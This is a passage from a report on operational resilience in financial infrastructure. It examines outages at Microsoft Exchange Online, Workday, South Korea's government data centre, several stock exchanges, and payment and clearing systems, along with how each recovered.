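| Nov 12, about 01:20 | 15 hours before | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange gateway |
| Nov 12, 16:20 | 0 | Servers begin to freeze and users lose their mailboxes |
| Nov 12, before 18:20 | Under 2 hours | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
| Nov 13, 07:20 | 15 hours | Engineers start installing a corrected version |
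| Nov 13, 14:17 | 21 h 57 min | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| Nov 13, 16:10 | 23 h 50 min | Disruption to users ends |
| Nov 14, 04:15 | 35 h 55 min | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The first failover only increased the load on the gateway, and a second one brought it down. When servers froze, Microsoft's software automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which is the right response to an ordinary breakdown. But heavy load triggered this defect, so each transfer of traffic made another freeze more likely. If a fraction f of equal servers stops and all the traffic keeps arriving, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load. Losing 14% of the servers therefore raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% makes it five times normal. Microsoft's barriers between regions also did not stop the failure from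 spreading.

Repair was slow because the faulty change was months old, so the usual tools for undoing recent changes didn't help. Whenever engineers restarted a server, the waiting traffic swamped it. They therefore installed the corrected code and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, had email again after nearly 18 hours, about six hours before the official end (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). Customers in the last regions to return waited longer, so a single figure for the whole outage doesn't reflect how much recovery times varied.

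Full recovery took another half day. Users could reach their mailboxes by 16:10 on Friday, but Microsoft was still monitoring the system and clearing delayed email until early Saturday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Mail systems normally stop trying to deliver a message after a set period. Microsoft extended that period from 24 hours to 48, a sensible change because the outage lasted almost exactly 24 hours. It found no business email that was permanently lost. Some messages to private mailboxes that nobody had opened for more than 30 days expired, and Microsoft has not disclosed how many, according to Estadão's *Microsoft admite que pane no Outlook fez emails serem perdidos* (2026).

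The outage also weakened some of Microsoft's defences, which made email fraud easier that day. Its software for removing malicious messages after delivery ran late because it lacked current information about threats. Some users who clicked on a link could skip the safety check, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

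Microsoft says Exchange Online cannot switch away from this gateway "for scale reasons", meaning that no other system is big enough to take the load. The company plans to divide the gateway into separate pools for different services by the end of March 2027, so that a problem in one no longer disrupts another. However, each pool will have less spare capacity to cover a shortage in another. Microsoft also promised extra servers, which should partly make up for this.

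### Workday, November 2026

One day after the Microsoft failure, Workday, whose software handles payroll and personnel records for large employers, had an outage that began in its own backup system. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) describes a disaster recovery test that touched production data, the live records that customers use. Seyfferth (2026) also names a backup test as the trigger in *Workday-Ausfall sperrt Beschäftigte aus ihren HR-Konten*. Workday's own notice more cautiously described a problem in its disaster-recovery environment that left production data inconsistent. A Florida university passed the notice on to its staff, and EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) summarises it.

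Data should flow only from the live system to the recovery system. A test can break this rule because it makes the recovery system behave as if it were live. If someone has left open a connection meant for real emergencies, the recovery system may write its changes into the real records, or both systems may process the same job. It is unclear which of these happened at Workday. In either case the records become inconsistent, and more copying would only spread the inconsistencies.

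Workday responded by putting all customers in one of its groups, WD1, into maintenance mode while it investigated. Deliberately locking people out was probably the right choice. A payroll system that stays open while its records are inconsistent can pay the wrong people, and every new entry makes the records harder to correct.

*Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists Walmart and Target among the employers whose staff could not access payroll, timekeeping, leave and benefits. *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026) puts the number of affected businesses at about 11,500. That is close to Workday's whole customer list, so it is probably too high for an outage in one group. News coverage gives the date but no reliable restoration time, so the case is better evidence of a mechanism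 than of a duration.

The more realistic tests, such as restoring a real system as 28 banks did for the ECB, also come closest to live data. After Workday's experience, it is better to build a test system that cannot write to the live one than to test less. Separating the systems this way costs more and makes the test slightly less like a real emergency.

### South Korea, September 2025

The National Information Resources Service runs data centres for South Korea's ministries. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers at its Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion backup batteries when one caught fire. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put out the fire.

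Officials first announced that 647 government systems had stopped, then raised the number to 709 about two weeks later. Staff had drawn up the first list without the software that kept track of what the centre ran, because the fire had knocked that out too. The services that stopped included the postal service's banking, the mobile identity card and the main website for official documents.

Officials restored the most important systems first. The post office had its banking back in about two days, and roughly half of the 709 systems were working by around October 20. The last ones returned at the end of December, about three months after the fire.

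The fire destroyed 96 of the 709 systems. The rest stopped because they had lost power or cooling, because smoke and dust had got into the equipment, or because they depended on something that had burned. Most of the 709 systems had copies of their data, but only a few dozen had standby computers elsewhere to run on. A dedicated backup centre in the city of Gongju had been in preparation for years but was not yet in service. In practice, most of the government had at best a cold site to fall back on, and many systems had no backup site at all.

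One system, G-Drive, had no backup. It was an online store where civil servants kept their working files, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes. The Ministry of Personnel Management was hit worst because it had told its staff to keep all their work there. The government said the store had been too large to back up, but that is hard to accept as a technical reason. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, the first full copy would have taken about eight days, and later backups would have needed to send only the changes. The government would have had to pay for a second set of disks, though, and before the fire nobody had to justify not buying them.

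G-Drive could not have been restored, however long the recovery took. Staff could only collect what they had emailed to colleagues, saved on their own computers or filed in other government systems. The resilience calculation in the first section assumes that service eventually returns to normal, which does not happen when data is lost and no copy exists.

### If someone had caused the failures

None of these operators faced an attacker. *Outlook outage* (Cabral and Combs, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out hackers. The US secretary of state said officials had no evidence that a malicious actor was behind the outages that November week, which also included a halt to flights across the United States.

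The four cases don't show how often failover fails, because the public record consists mostly of failures. When failover works, customers barely notice and newspapers don't cover it. The disruption from an attack that disabled one site but left sound data at another might well last only minutes or a few hours. Quick recovery is most plausible in this situation, which the standby sites of large clearing houses are designed to handle.

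A competent attacker would try to prevent a clean switch to the backup. Main and standby systems commonly run the same software and often trust the same administrators' passwords, so a flaw or stolen password that opens one will tend to open the other. Microsoft's defect shows that having many servers helps little when they all share a fault. An intruder could also alter data slowly, so that the changes are copied to the standby system, or strike on a holiday night or a busy morning, whereas the CME and Microsoft failures came at bad times by chance.

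The Korean fire also suggests that cyberattacks can be hard to reverse even when they leave equipment intact. About 600 of the 709 systems did not burn, but many of them still took weeks to return. Recovery was slow because operators had too few standby machines, had to work out which systems depended on which, and had to restore them in a particular order. If an attacker had wiped the software on the same systems, operators would have faced nearly all of that work, plus the job of restoring from a clean copy.

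An attack also makes the best remedy for CME's mistake, a fixed time limit for switching, less safe. The limit works well for a cooling failure because the standby in another state is almost certainly healthy. If the cause might be an intruder, switching after 30 minutes could expose the last good system to the same person. Managers would need to know within those 30 minutes which kind of failure they had, and CME misjudged how long its problem would last even though it knew the cause was heat.

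## Reopening a stock or futures exchange

An exchange may have to stay shut even after all its computers are running again. Each broker keeps its own record of the orders it has sent and the trades it has made, and after a sudden stop those records may not match the exchange's. If trading restarts before they match, some customers will buy the same shares twice and others will think they have sold shares they still own.

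### The steps before trading restarts

Staff have to decide what to do with resting orders, which are offers to buy or sell that stay in the exchange's system until someone accepts them. Suppose a fund had an order to buy 1,000 shares when the exchange stopped, and its broker then bought the shares elsewhere. If the old order is still live when trading restarts, the fund may end up with 2,000. The simplest remedy is to cancel all resting orders and ask brokers to send them again, but this makes work for every broker.

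The exchange also has to decide which trades stand, because its computers may have matched a buyer with a seller without telling either of them. Citadel Securities (2021), a large market maker, reviewed nine exchange outages between 2019 and 2021. It complained that exchanges had left known duplicate trades unresolved and had cancelled other trades days later, even when both sides recognised them.

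Brokers then need price feeds. On March 31, 2015, NYSE Arca, a sister of the New York Stock Exchange, restarted trading in 134 securities after a halt of about two hours, while one feed was still impaired. It ran that day's closing auctions without publishing the usual advance figures on that feed, and at least eight heavily traded funds closed well away from the value of their holdings. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), the timing made this worse because investment companies use closing prices on the last day of a quarter to report what they own.

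Enough brokers must also reconnect for prices to reflect the whole market, and they need notice before trading resumes. Citadel Securities wants at least 30 minutes' notice and a restart on the hour or half hour, so an exchange that is ready at 1:43 would reopen at 2:30. That rule would add 30 to 60 minutes after the exchange is ready. As a market maker, Citadel Securities benefits from extra time to prepare, but it also points to rushed reopenings that caused more risk than a longer closure would have.

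Most exchanges restart with an auction. Brokers enter, change and cancel orders while nothing trades, and the exchange then picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $102, 200 at up to $101 and 400 at up to $100. Sellers offer 200 shares at $99 or more, 250 at $100 or more and 300 at $101 or more. At $100, buyers want 900 shares but only 450 are for sale, so 450 would trade. At $101, buyers want 500 and sellers offer 750, so 500 would trade. At $102, only 300 would trade, so the auction price is $101.

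A poorly designed auction can prolong the disruption. On August 24, 2015, when prices were swinging wildly, NYSE Arca allowed reopening prices to differ from the last trade by only 1% to 5%, depending on the share price. Many securities reopened at prices that were still wrong, moved sharply and paused again. Of the 302 Arca-listed securities that paused that day, 201 did so more than once.

Starting trading without an auction can be worse. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange accidentally ran its main and backup systems at the same time, and the main one treated the opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities as already finished, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges NYSE for failing to establish policies and procedures*. The resulting price swings led to trading pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades (Bloomberg Government, *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied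 to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil*, 2026).

Even a good auction doesn't bring normal trading back until market makers return, and some of them hesitated after CME's cooling failure in 2025.

### New York, July 2015

Before trading began on July 8, 2015, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) installed new software on one of its trading units, the computers that match buyers with sellers. The gateways that connect customers to the exchange were not configured correctly for the new software. Staff updated the gateways before the 9:30 a.m. opening, but this led to more communication problems, according to *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday* (Lorenzetti, 2015).

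According to the SEC's later reconstruction, alerts about lost connections began at about 10:45 and covered 22 of the 25 main trading units by 11:14. Other trading venues had already started sending their orders elsewhere. The exchange's president ordered a halt at 11:27, and it took effect at 11:32, about 47 minutes after the first alerts.

Staff then cancelled orders, checked trades with customers, restarted the gateways and finally restarted the whole system. They kept the long-standing orders that institutions had marked "good-till-cancel", according to Spokane Public Radio (2015). A floor trader told the New York Times that staff had to cancel some 700,000 orders by hand, according to a live blog archived by News Sniffer.

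In 2015, NYSE reopened at 3:10 p.m., 50 minutes before the close, after a halt of 3 hours and 38 minutes. It skipped the reopening auction but held the closing auction on time (Engadget's *Trading stopped on New York Stock Exchange due to 'technical issue' (update)* (2015)). Skipping the reopening auction was less risky than it would be on an exchange whose products trade nowhere else, because other venues had traded the same shares all afternoon, which provided a current price.

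NYSE had a backup site in Chicago, but its president, Tom Farley, said it chose not to use the site because traders would have had to re-route their orders (Flanagan, 2015, *NYSE Outage Draws Scrutiny*). The SEC later found that the backup plan was inadequate. For about a year from November 2015, when the relevant part of Regulation SCI took effect, NYSE planned to rely on Arca's backup system in a wide-scale disruption. In 2018 NYSE and two sister exchanges paid $14 million to settle this and several other charges, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

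The halt did little visible damage. NYSE handled only about 20% of US share trading, and the main indices closed near their pre-halt levels.

### Tokyo, October 2020

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system, arrowhead, keeps shared files on two storage devices. At 7:04 a.m. on October 1, 2020, a memory card failed in one of them, and the other should have taken over within 30 seconds. It could do so either immediately, on receiving a message that the first device had failed, or after 15 seconds without a heartbeat signal from that device.

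The exchange had turned off the immediate method. According to the manual from its supplier, Fujitsu, the 15-second method would still work, but that passage predated a change to the product. After the change, if the immediate method was off, a failure message also kept the 15-second method from starting. The standby would therefore have replaced a device that failed without sending a message, but it did not replace one that reported its own failure. The switch worked in every test because testers had only cut the heartbeat connection. Outside directors of the parent company, Japan Exchange Group, reported these details after an investigation.

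Trading should have begun at 9:00, but engineers failed five times to force the switch before a command worked at 9:26. The exchange had announced at 8:36 that it would not open, but its normal controls for stopping trading needed the broken storage, so at 8:54 staff cut the network link to brokers. However, arrowhead kept matching the orders it already held. Notices of these trades piled up unsent, and about a minute of price data reached the public after 9:00. At 9:11 the exchange told users that the data were invalid.

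The Tokyo Stock Exchange could then reopen with or without restarting arrowhead, its trading system. Without a restart, arrowhead would have sent brokers notices of trades that the exchange had just declared invalid, and the day's reference prices would already have changed. A restart would have erased those trades, but it would also have erased every order, and brokers' own systems would still have shown those orders as sent.

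On October 1, 2020, engineers repaired the Tokyo Stock Exchange's storage 2 hours and 22 minutes after it failed, but the market opened 24 hours late. Staff had asked brokers whether they could resend their orders, and only a limited number could. The exchange's contingency plan called for brokers representing 50% of trading value to be ready, and it judged that those who were ready would probably fall short. It called off trading for the day at 11:45. In its *Report on the Cash Equity Trading System Failure on Oct. 1* (2020), the exchange admitted that it had no agreement with brokers about a restart and had never tested one with them.

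Given how few brokers were ready, staying shut was probably right, but a rule and a rehearsal beforehand could have removed most of the reason for it. The exchange has since written the rule, and Japan Exchange Group's *Trading resumption through a system reboot* explains it. A restart cancels all orders, and brokers normally send them again. Trades stand if brokers have already received notice of them, and prices restart from that morning's reference level. In January 2021 a working group still expected reopening after a restart to be difficult until the supporting systems and tests were complete, according to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 5th Meeting* (2021).

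### New Zealand, August 2020

New Zealand's exchange, NZX, closed because of a denial-of-service attack that never reached its trading platform. Starting on August 25, 2020, attackers flooded its network with traffic from abroad. The same campaign targeted more than 100 organisations around the world, according to The Star's *How a dated cyberattack brought a stock exchange to its knees* (2021).

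The flood of traffic blocked NZX's website and the system on which listed companies publish announcements. Regulators require the exchange to post those announcements, since otherwise some traders could act on news that others had not seen. NZX therefore halted its share and bond markets at about 3:57 p.m., with roughly an hour of trading left (NZX's *Connectivity Issue* (2020)). The next day it halted them from about 11:24 a.m. to 3 p.m. It halted trading on four days in all.

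NZX ended the halts mostly by changing its procedures. A review it commissioned from the security company InPhySec found that NZX had halted trading voluntarily because it treated its website as one of its most critical systems. Once it had a contingency arrangement for the website, the attacks caused no more halts (NZX (2020)).

InPhySec also judged the attacks more severe than anyone could reasonably have forecast. But New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority found that NZX could not cope even with the weaker early attacks and that better crisis planning would have avoided the halts, according to iStart's *Regulator slams NZX DDoS failure*. The authority's argument is stronger, because a second way to publish announcements would have worked however large the attack was. The authority's *2025 Market Operator Obligations Review* still recommended that NZX examine its recovery arrangements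 for more extreme events.

### How long exchanges stay shut

The table below ranks 15 outages by the trading time lost on the day. The times for NYSE, NYSE Arca, Tokyo and New Zealand come from official statements. The others are rounded from press and brokers' accounts, so they are less exact.

| Market and date | Cause | Trading time lost |
|---|---|---|
| EDGX (US), July 6, 2015 | System fault | 30 minutes |
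| New Zealand, August 25, 2020 | Denial-of-service attack | About 1 hour, to the close |
| London, August 16, 2019 | Software | 1 h 40 min |
| NYSE Arca, March 31, 2015 | Software | About 1 h 55 min |
| Toronto, February 27, 2020 | Overloaded messaging system | About 2 hours, to the close |
| Frankfurt (Xetra and Eurex), July 1, 2020 | Trading-system fault | About 3 hours |
| Euronext, October 19, 2020 | Software | About 3 hours |
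| Nasdaq-listed shares, August 22, 2013 | Price-feed software | About 3 hours |
| New Zealand, August 26, 2020 | Denial-of-service attack | 3 h 36 min |
| NYSE, July 8, 2015 | Software | 3 h 38 min |
| India (NSE), February 24, 2021 | Telecom and storage faults | About 4 hours |
| Frankfurt (Xetra and Eurex), April 14, 2020 | Trading-system fault | Over 4 hours |
| Tokyo, October 1, 2020 | Storage hardware | 5 hours, the whole day |
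| Australia, November 16, 2020 | Software | About 5½ hours, to the close |
| CME, November 2025 | Cooling failure | Just over 10 hours |

The median outage lasted about three hours, and CME's was the longest. Ten of the 15 clearly lasted more than two hours, and Toronto's lasted about two. Every market reopened by the next business day, which is the legal target for trading in the United States. These figures count only lost trading time, which makes outages look shorter at exchanges with short hours. Tokyo could not lose more than five hours in a day, whereas CME trades almost around the clock.

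The table over-represents long and famous failures, and more than half of its cases come from 2020. In IOSCO's broader survey, *Market Outages* (2024), regulators in 24 jurisdictions reported 42 outages on listing exchanges from 2018 to 2022, with the annual count falling from 16 to three. Most exchanges resumed trading in the same session, at their main site. A typical outage is therefore probably shorter than the table suggests.

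None of those 42 outages came from a cyberattack. New Zealand was not in the survey, and its two rows in the table describe a single campaign that changed no orders or trades. The record therefore contains no case of an exchange reopening after an intruder had altered its order book. Brokers' own records would help staff find false entries, but comparing them would add to the work that kept the Tokyo exchange shut for a day.

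India's regulator has tried to shorten outages by giving exchanges 45 minutes to restore critical systems from a backup site, according to Moneylife's *SEBI TAC Questions Failure of NSE Management in Shifting Operations*. The 45 minutes start when managers declare a disaster, which they must do within 30 minutes of the incident, so recovery should take no more than 75 minutes in total.

### What a pause costs

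A market can close without physically hurting anyone, and closing prevents new errors. NYSE's regular session lasts six and a half hours, which leaves engineers more than 17 hours to work before the next opening. Pauses are easiest to tolerate in the United States, where many venues trade the same shares and a combined feed shows prices from all of them.

Elsewhere, other venues help much less, and in most of the jurisdictions that gave IOSCO feedback they did little to soften an outage even where they existed. Without prices from the main exchange, traders were unsure what a share was worth. Some also didn't know whether their original orders had gone through, so they could not safely place them again. Traders also gain nothing by moving to another venue if too few others move with them.

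A trading halt hurts those who need to trade that day. If a trader holds 100 oil futures, each for 1,000 barrels, and oil falls by $3 a barrel in other markets during the halt, the trader loses $300,000 with no chance to sell on the way down. The trader also still faces a margin call, which is a demand for more cash to cover the loss. A company that wanted to hedge, or protect itself against a price change, stays exposed until trading resumes. Without a closing price, funds and derivatives are also harder to value.

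A steady index after a halt, as in July 2015, is little evidence of how the halt affected people who could not trade, because an index measures only prices. Exchanges sometimes halt trading deliberately, as the London Metal Exchange did with nickel in 2022, but a pause that protects one side of a trade can cost the other side its profits.

A halt of a few hours at one of several share exchanges on a calm day does almost no harm, but losing the only market for a contract for a full day while prices are crashing could bankrupt firms that would have survived if they had been able to trade. An attacker could choose such a day, and might not need to attack the exchange itself. Tokyo's exchange stayed shut because too few brokers were ready, so an attack that disabled the brokers behind more than half of its trading could also keep it shut.

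## Failures in payments, settlement and clearing

Closing an exchange stops new trades, but people still have to pay for the ones they have already made. Central banks, clearing houses and securities depositories handle this in separate systems. If one of these systems stops, debts that are already due go unpaid.

### From trade to settlement

When a pension fund buys shares, the two sides at first exchange only promises. The next step is clearing, in which a clearing house works out what each broker owes and becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. A broker that bought 1,000 shares of a company and sold 900 then has to receive only 100. The clearing house also collects margin, a deposit that should cover its losses if a broker fails before paying.

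Settlement comes last, when the shares move in a depository's records and the money moves between banks' accounts at the central bank. This happens one business day after the trade in the United States and two business days after in the EU and Australia. The European Commission has proposed that the EU move to one day in October 2027, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). Staff would then have one less day to fix a fault before payment is due.

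Banks also send each other large payments unrelated to shares. Most central banks settle these one at a time as they arrive, which is called real-time gross settlement (RTGS).

Banks rely on incoming payments to make their own. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $95 million, C owes A $90 million, and each has $10 million in its account. When everyone pays, $30 million in cash is enough to settle $285 million of debts. If A's computers fail and it cannot pay, B has only $10 million towards the $95 million it owes C, and C then runs short too, even though B and C are solvent and their computers work.

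The end of the day matters because central banks lend freely to banks during the day and expect repayment by the close. A bank that is still short then has to borrow overnight, and interest and penalties usually run by the day. A payment that is five hours late therefore costs almost nothing if it arrives before the close, but missing the close by even five minutes can leave someone short until morning. Operators can often prevent this harm by closing later.

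### The Bank of New York, 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. Whenever it received bonds for a buyer, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, Fedwire, automatically deducted the price from the bank's account at the Fed. The bank then passed the bonds on and the buyer's payment refilled the account, so overdrafts were normally short.

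On Wednesday, November 20, the bank handled a record volume. A flaw made its new software fail at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, reconstruct what followed. On Thursday morning the bank told the New York Fed only that it was still finishing Wednesday's work. It could receive bonds but not pass them on, so money left its account and none came back. By 2:15 p.m. it owed the Fed more than $20 billion and expected to be working again by 6 or 7 p.m. But at 8:30 p.m. it was processing very few transactions and owed nearly $30 billion.

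The Fed kept Fedwire open until 2:15 the next morning to let the bank raise money and deliver whatever bonds it could. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets. On Friday the computers were still not fully working, and by 11 a.m. the bank had run up another $2 billion overdraft. The Fed stopped accepting bonds for the bank's account for about 90 minutes, and some other firms became less willing or able to send securities even to each other. The bank fixed the problem later that day and repaid the Fed.

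The rescue was safe for the Fed because the fault had trapped customers' Treasury bonds in the bank's account, where they served as collateral. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that if the Fed had refused to pay, other firms would have been short of cash and other banks would have gone into overdraft (Volcker, 1985).

The Fed charged 7.5% on the $22.6 billion loan, less than banks were charging each other that day, and one night's interest came to about $4.7 million. Ennis and Price warn that banks that expect such help will spend less on backup sites and testing. They also doubt that outsiders needed protection, since everyone in the clearing system has contracts and can bargain for reliability. But on Friday the reluctance to deal spread to transactions in which the Bank of New York had no part, which weakens that argument. Their warning about spending is stronger, and Volcker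 also thought a penalty rate might be needed. In May 1986 the Fed announced a policy on exceptionally large loans that result from computer breakdowns.

### Clearing a backlog

Once a payment system is running again, it has to process the payments that piled up during the outage as well as new ones. Let λ be the normal number of payments per hour, μ the most the system can process per hour, and T the length of the outage in hours. When the system restarts, λT payments are waiting. It processes μ an hour while λ new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by μ − λ an hour, and the time to clear it is

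$$t = \frac{\lambda T}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a payment system with a maximum capacity 25% above normal volume goes down for 10 hours, and payments keep arriving at the normal rate of λ an hour, the queue reaches 10λ payments. Once service resumes, the queue shrinks by 0.25λ an hour and takes 40 hours to clear, so full recovery comes 50 hours after the outage began. Because the queue grows and shrinks at steady rates, the total delay is ½ × 50 × 10λ = 250λ payment-hours, four fifths of which occurs after service resumes.

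The same queue clears in 10 hours if capacity is twice normal volume, and never clears if capacity only equals normal volume. It clears faster at night, because few new payments arrive and nearly all the capacity goes to the queue. If none arrive, the time falls to λT/μ, which is 8 hours instead of 40 in the 25% example.

The Bank of England's RTGS system had a lot of spare capacity in 2023. On August 14 a database problem kept the system from opening at 6 a.m., and staff restored it at around 11:30, according to Central Banking's *BoE's RTGS system goes down for nearly six hours*. The Bank of England's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23* calls it a six-hour disruption. At 4:45 p.m. the Bank expected to settle all of the day's payments by the 6 p.m. close (Bank of England's *RTGS / CHAPS*, 2023). If payments normally arrive evenly over the 12-hour day,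 settling them all by then would mean doing a day's work in about half a day, which requires a capacity of at least about twice the normal volume.

CHAPS, the British system for large payments, handles about £350 billion a day, according to City AM's *Bank of England outage hits key payments systems processing billions*. If the outage delayed half of a day's payments by value, it held up roughly £175 billion for a few hours. Some of that money was for house purchases, so some buyers may have had to wait to move in.

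On October 20, 2014, a routine change to the list of members of CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, stopped the system for about nine hours, according to the Bank of England's *Independent review of RTGS outage on 20 October 2014*. The Bank extended CHAPS's hours to 8 p.m. and processed all 142,759 payments that banks had submitted by the new deadline (Finextra's *UK's high value payment system Chaps goes down*).

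The formula gives a minimum, because it assumes every waiting payment can go through as soon as the computer reaches it. In the three-bank example, B's payment to C cannot settle until A has paid B, however fast the computer is. Staff may also have to check some payments by hand.

### The euro area, February 2025

Euro-area banks settle with each other through a group of systems called TARGET. Its largest part, T2, settled an average of €1.9 trillion a day in 2025, and T2S, which settles securities trades, averaged €1.1 trillion, according to the ECB. On February 27, 2025, a storage component failed, and so did the mechanism that should have taken over from it. T2S stopped working at 8:07 a.m. and T2 at 10:15 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

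Technicians first blamed the database that the two systems share. Bad data would have made switching to the backup useless, so central bank staff searched the transactions for an error that did not exist. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that they found the broken hardware only in the afternoon. They began the switch shortly before 4 p.m., completed it at 5:15 and resumed settlement at 6.

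Nearly eight hours passed before staff began the switch and restart, which took a little over two hours. This is one of the few measurements of how much delay the mere suspicion of bad data can cause. The ECB's annual report gives the outage as about 10 hours for T2 and 8 for T2S, but the start times suggest that the two figures are swapped.

At 11:30 a.m. managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments such as margin calls. Staff had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through, roughly one for every 10,000 that T2 settles on an average day. Settling the right few dozen payments can prevent a default elsewhere, but entering them by hand did not shorten the queue.

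Operators absorbed most of the delay by extending their hours. T2 closed at about midnight instead of 6 p.m., and some central bank staff worked until early morning. The Swiss exchange group SIX also extended its settlement day and opened normally on Friday, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025).

On its busiest day of 2025, T2 settled 692,911 payments, 61% more than its average of 431,067, so its capacity is at least that high. At that rate, the queue after an outage of 7¾ hours would take nearly 13 hours to clear if new payments kept arriving at the normal rate, but only about 5 hours if none did. T2 took about six hours, in the evening, which fits the backlog formula. Euro-area banks also held an average of €2.5 trillion in spare cash at the central bank in December 2025, more than T2 settles in a day, so most payments could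 settle without waiting for incoming money.

The outage delayed welfare payments to more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks, and salaries or pensions to many Austrians. The next day was the end of the month, when far more people expect to be paid. Alistair Milne of Loughborough Business School told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived.

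The number and value of trades that failed to settle also rose sharply, according to the EU's financial markets regulator (ESMA, 2025). Some were in currencies other than the euro, because firms had not received cash and securities they expected from T2S. National regulators told depositories not to charge the usual penalties for February 27 and 28. Clearstream, a large depository, was still correcting a small number of clients' positions on March 11. It did not declare the incident fully resolved until March 17, which was 18 days after T2S resumed.

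Outages as long as this are rare. MLex's *BOE reports five disruptions to its high-value payments system RTGS* (2025) covers a year in which Britain's system usually recovered within an hour. But TARGET had another long failure in October 2020, when staff completed the failover at around 10:30 p.m. on a Friday and finished the day's payments after 3 a.m., according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed*. It also had two shorter failures, on June 29 and July 6, 2026, which the ECB blamed on the same software update (The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*, 2026).

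### Australia, December 2024, and JPMorgan Chase, November 2026

Australia's share trades settle through CHESS, a system that dates from the 1990s. It adds up what each broker owes and is owed, then settles the differences in a single daily batch. On Friday, December 20, 2024, the batch failed. The exchange's operator, ASX, postponed it, and the trades due that day settled on Monday.

Australians trade several billion dollars' worth of shares on a typical day, so sellers went without a large sum over the weekend. But postponing a whole batch does fairly little harm, because it delays what each broker owes along with what it is owed. In the three-bank example, this is like A, B and C all agreeing to pay on Monday. The losers are people who had promised the money to someone outside the system, such as a seller who needed it that afternoon to buy a house.

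The Reserve Bank of Australia later concluded that ASX's settlement business did not meet the bank's standard for operational risk. ASX had begun replacing its CHESS settlement system with a blockchain system in 2017, but it abandoned the project in 2022 and planned the first phase of a second attempt for 2026, according to TradingPedia (2025).

JPMorgan Chase's failure on November 16, 2026, had a smaller effect, although it hit one of the largest banks in the United States. The bank blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises, not an attack. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that customers of several other banks noticed delays, mainly when sending money to Chase or receiving it from there. The payment network Zelle kept working. JPMorgan told ABC News that customers still had access to their accounts and funds,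 and processing returned to normal later that day, according to EconoTimes. The bank did not publish the value of the delayed transactions.

Unlike the Bank of New York, JPMorgan did not miss a night's settlement in November 2026. It was slow for hours on one day, so nobody needed a public emergency loan. The two failures differed more in timing than in size.

### How clearing houses absorb losses

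A clearing house can also fail with all its computers running. If a member cannot pay what it owes on its trades, the clearing house still has to pay everyone on the other side. Its rules set the order in which it uses other people's money:

1. the margin that the failed member has deposited;
2. the failed member's contribution to the default fund, a pool that all members pay into;
3. a slice of the clearing house's own capital;
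4. the other members' contributions to the default fund;
5. further payments that the clearing house can demand from surviving members.

Suppose a clearing house member fails and closing its positions costs $500 million. Its margin covers $300 million and its default fund contribution covers $40 million. The clearing house puts in $20 million of its own, and the remaining $140 million comes from the other members' contributions to the fund. Those members usually have to refill the fund within days, probably while markets are still falling.

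If the extra payments are not enough, many clearing houses may pay members only part of their gains or cancel contracts. If that also falls short, the clearing house is insolvent unless someone rescues it. Margin is meant to make this very unlikely, but it covers only price moves of the size the clearing house expected.

### Four clearing houses in trouble

The Paris sugar market had the longest closure. Sugar prices soared in 1974 and began to collapse in November. A large speculator could not meet the resulting margin calls. The clearing house had let the speculator's position grow too big and could not cover the losses. The authorities closed the market in early December, and it reopened in January 1976, about 13 months later. Members disputed in court what price the clearing house should use to settle the open contracts, because that price determined who would bear the loss.

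The company that guaranteed trades in Hong Kong share-index futures had capital of only HK$15 million when share prices crashed on October 19, 1987. The stock and futures exchanges closed for the remaining four days of the week while the government, banks and brokers put together a HK$2 billion rescue. On Monday, October 26, the share index fell by a third, and they had to add another HK$2 billion. If the guarantee had failed, investors who owned shares and had sold futures as protection would have lost that protection and probably rushed to sell the shares. The government recovered its money over the following years, partly from a levy on trading.

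Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm stayed open when one of its members defaulted in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded on his own account, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. Instead, the gap widened by 17 times its usual daily change, and he could not meet his margin call. Nasdaq auctioned his positions within about two days. The loss exceeded his deposits by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the other members paid €107 million, around two thirds of the default fund. The losses fell in the planned order, but the members were angry about paying for one man's bet. Sweden's regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor in January 2021, and Nasdaq appealed.

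In the fourth case, the London Metal Exchange (LME) halted trading before any member had defaulted. On March 8, 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne, largely because a Chinese producer had bet heavily that the price would fall. The LME's clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion in margin that day, and the exchange feared that several members would fail. It stopped trading and cancelled about $12 billion of trades from that morning.

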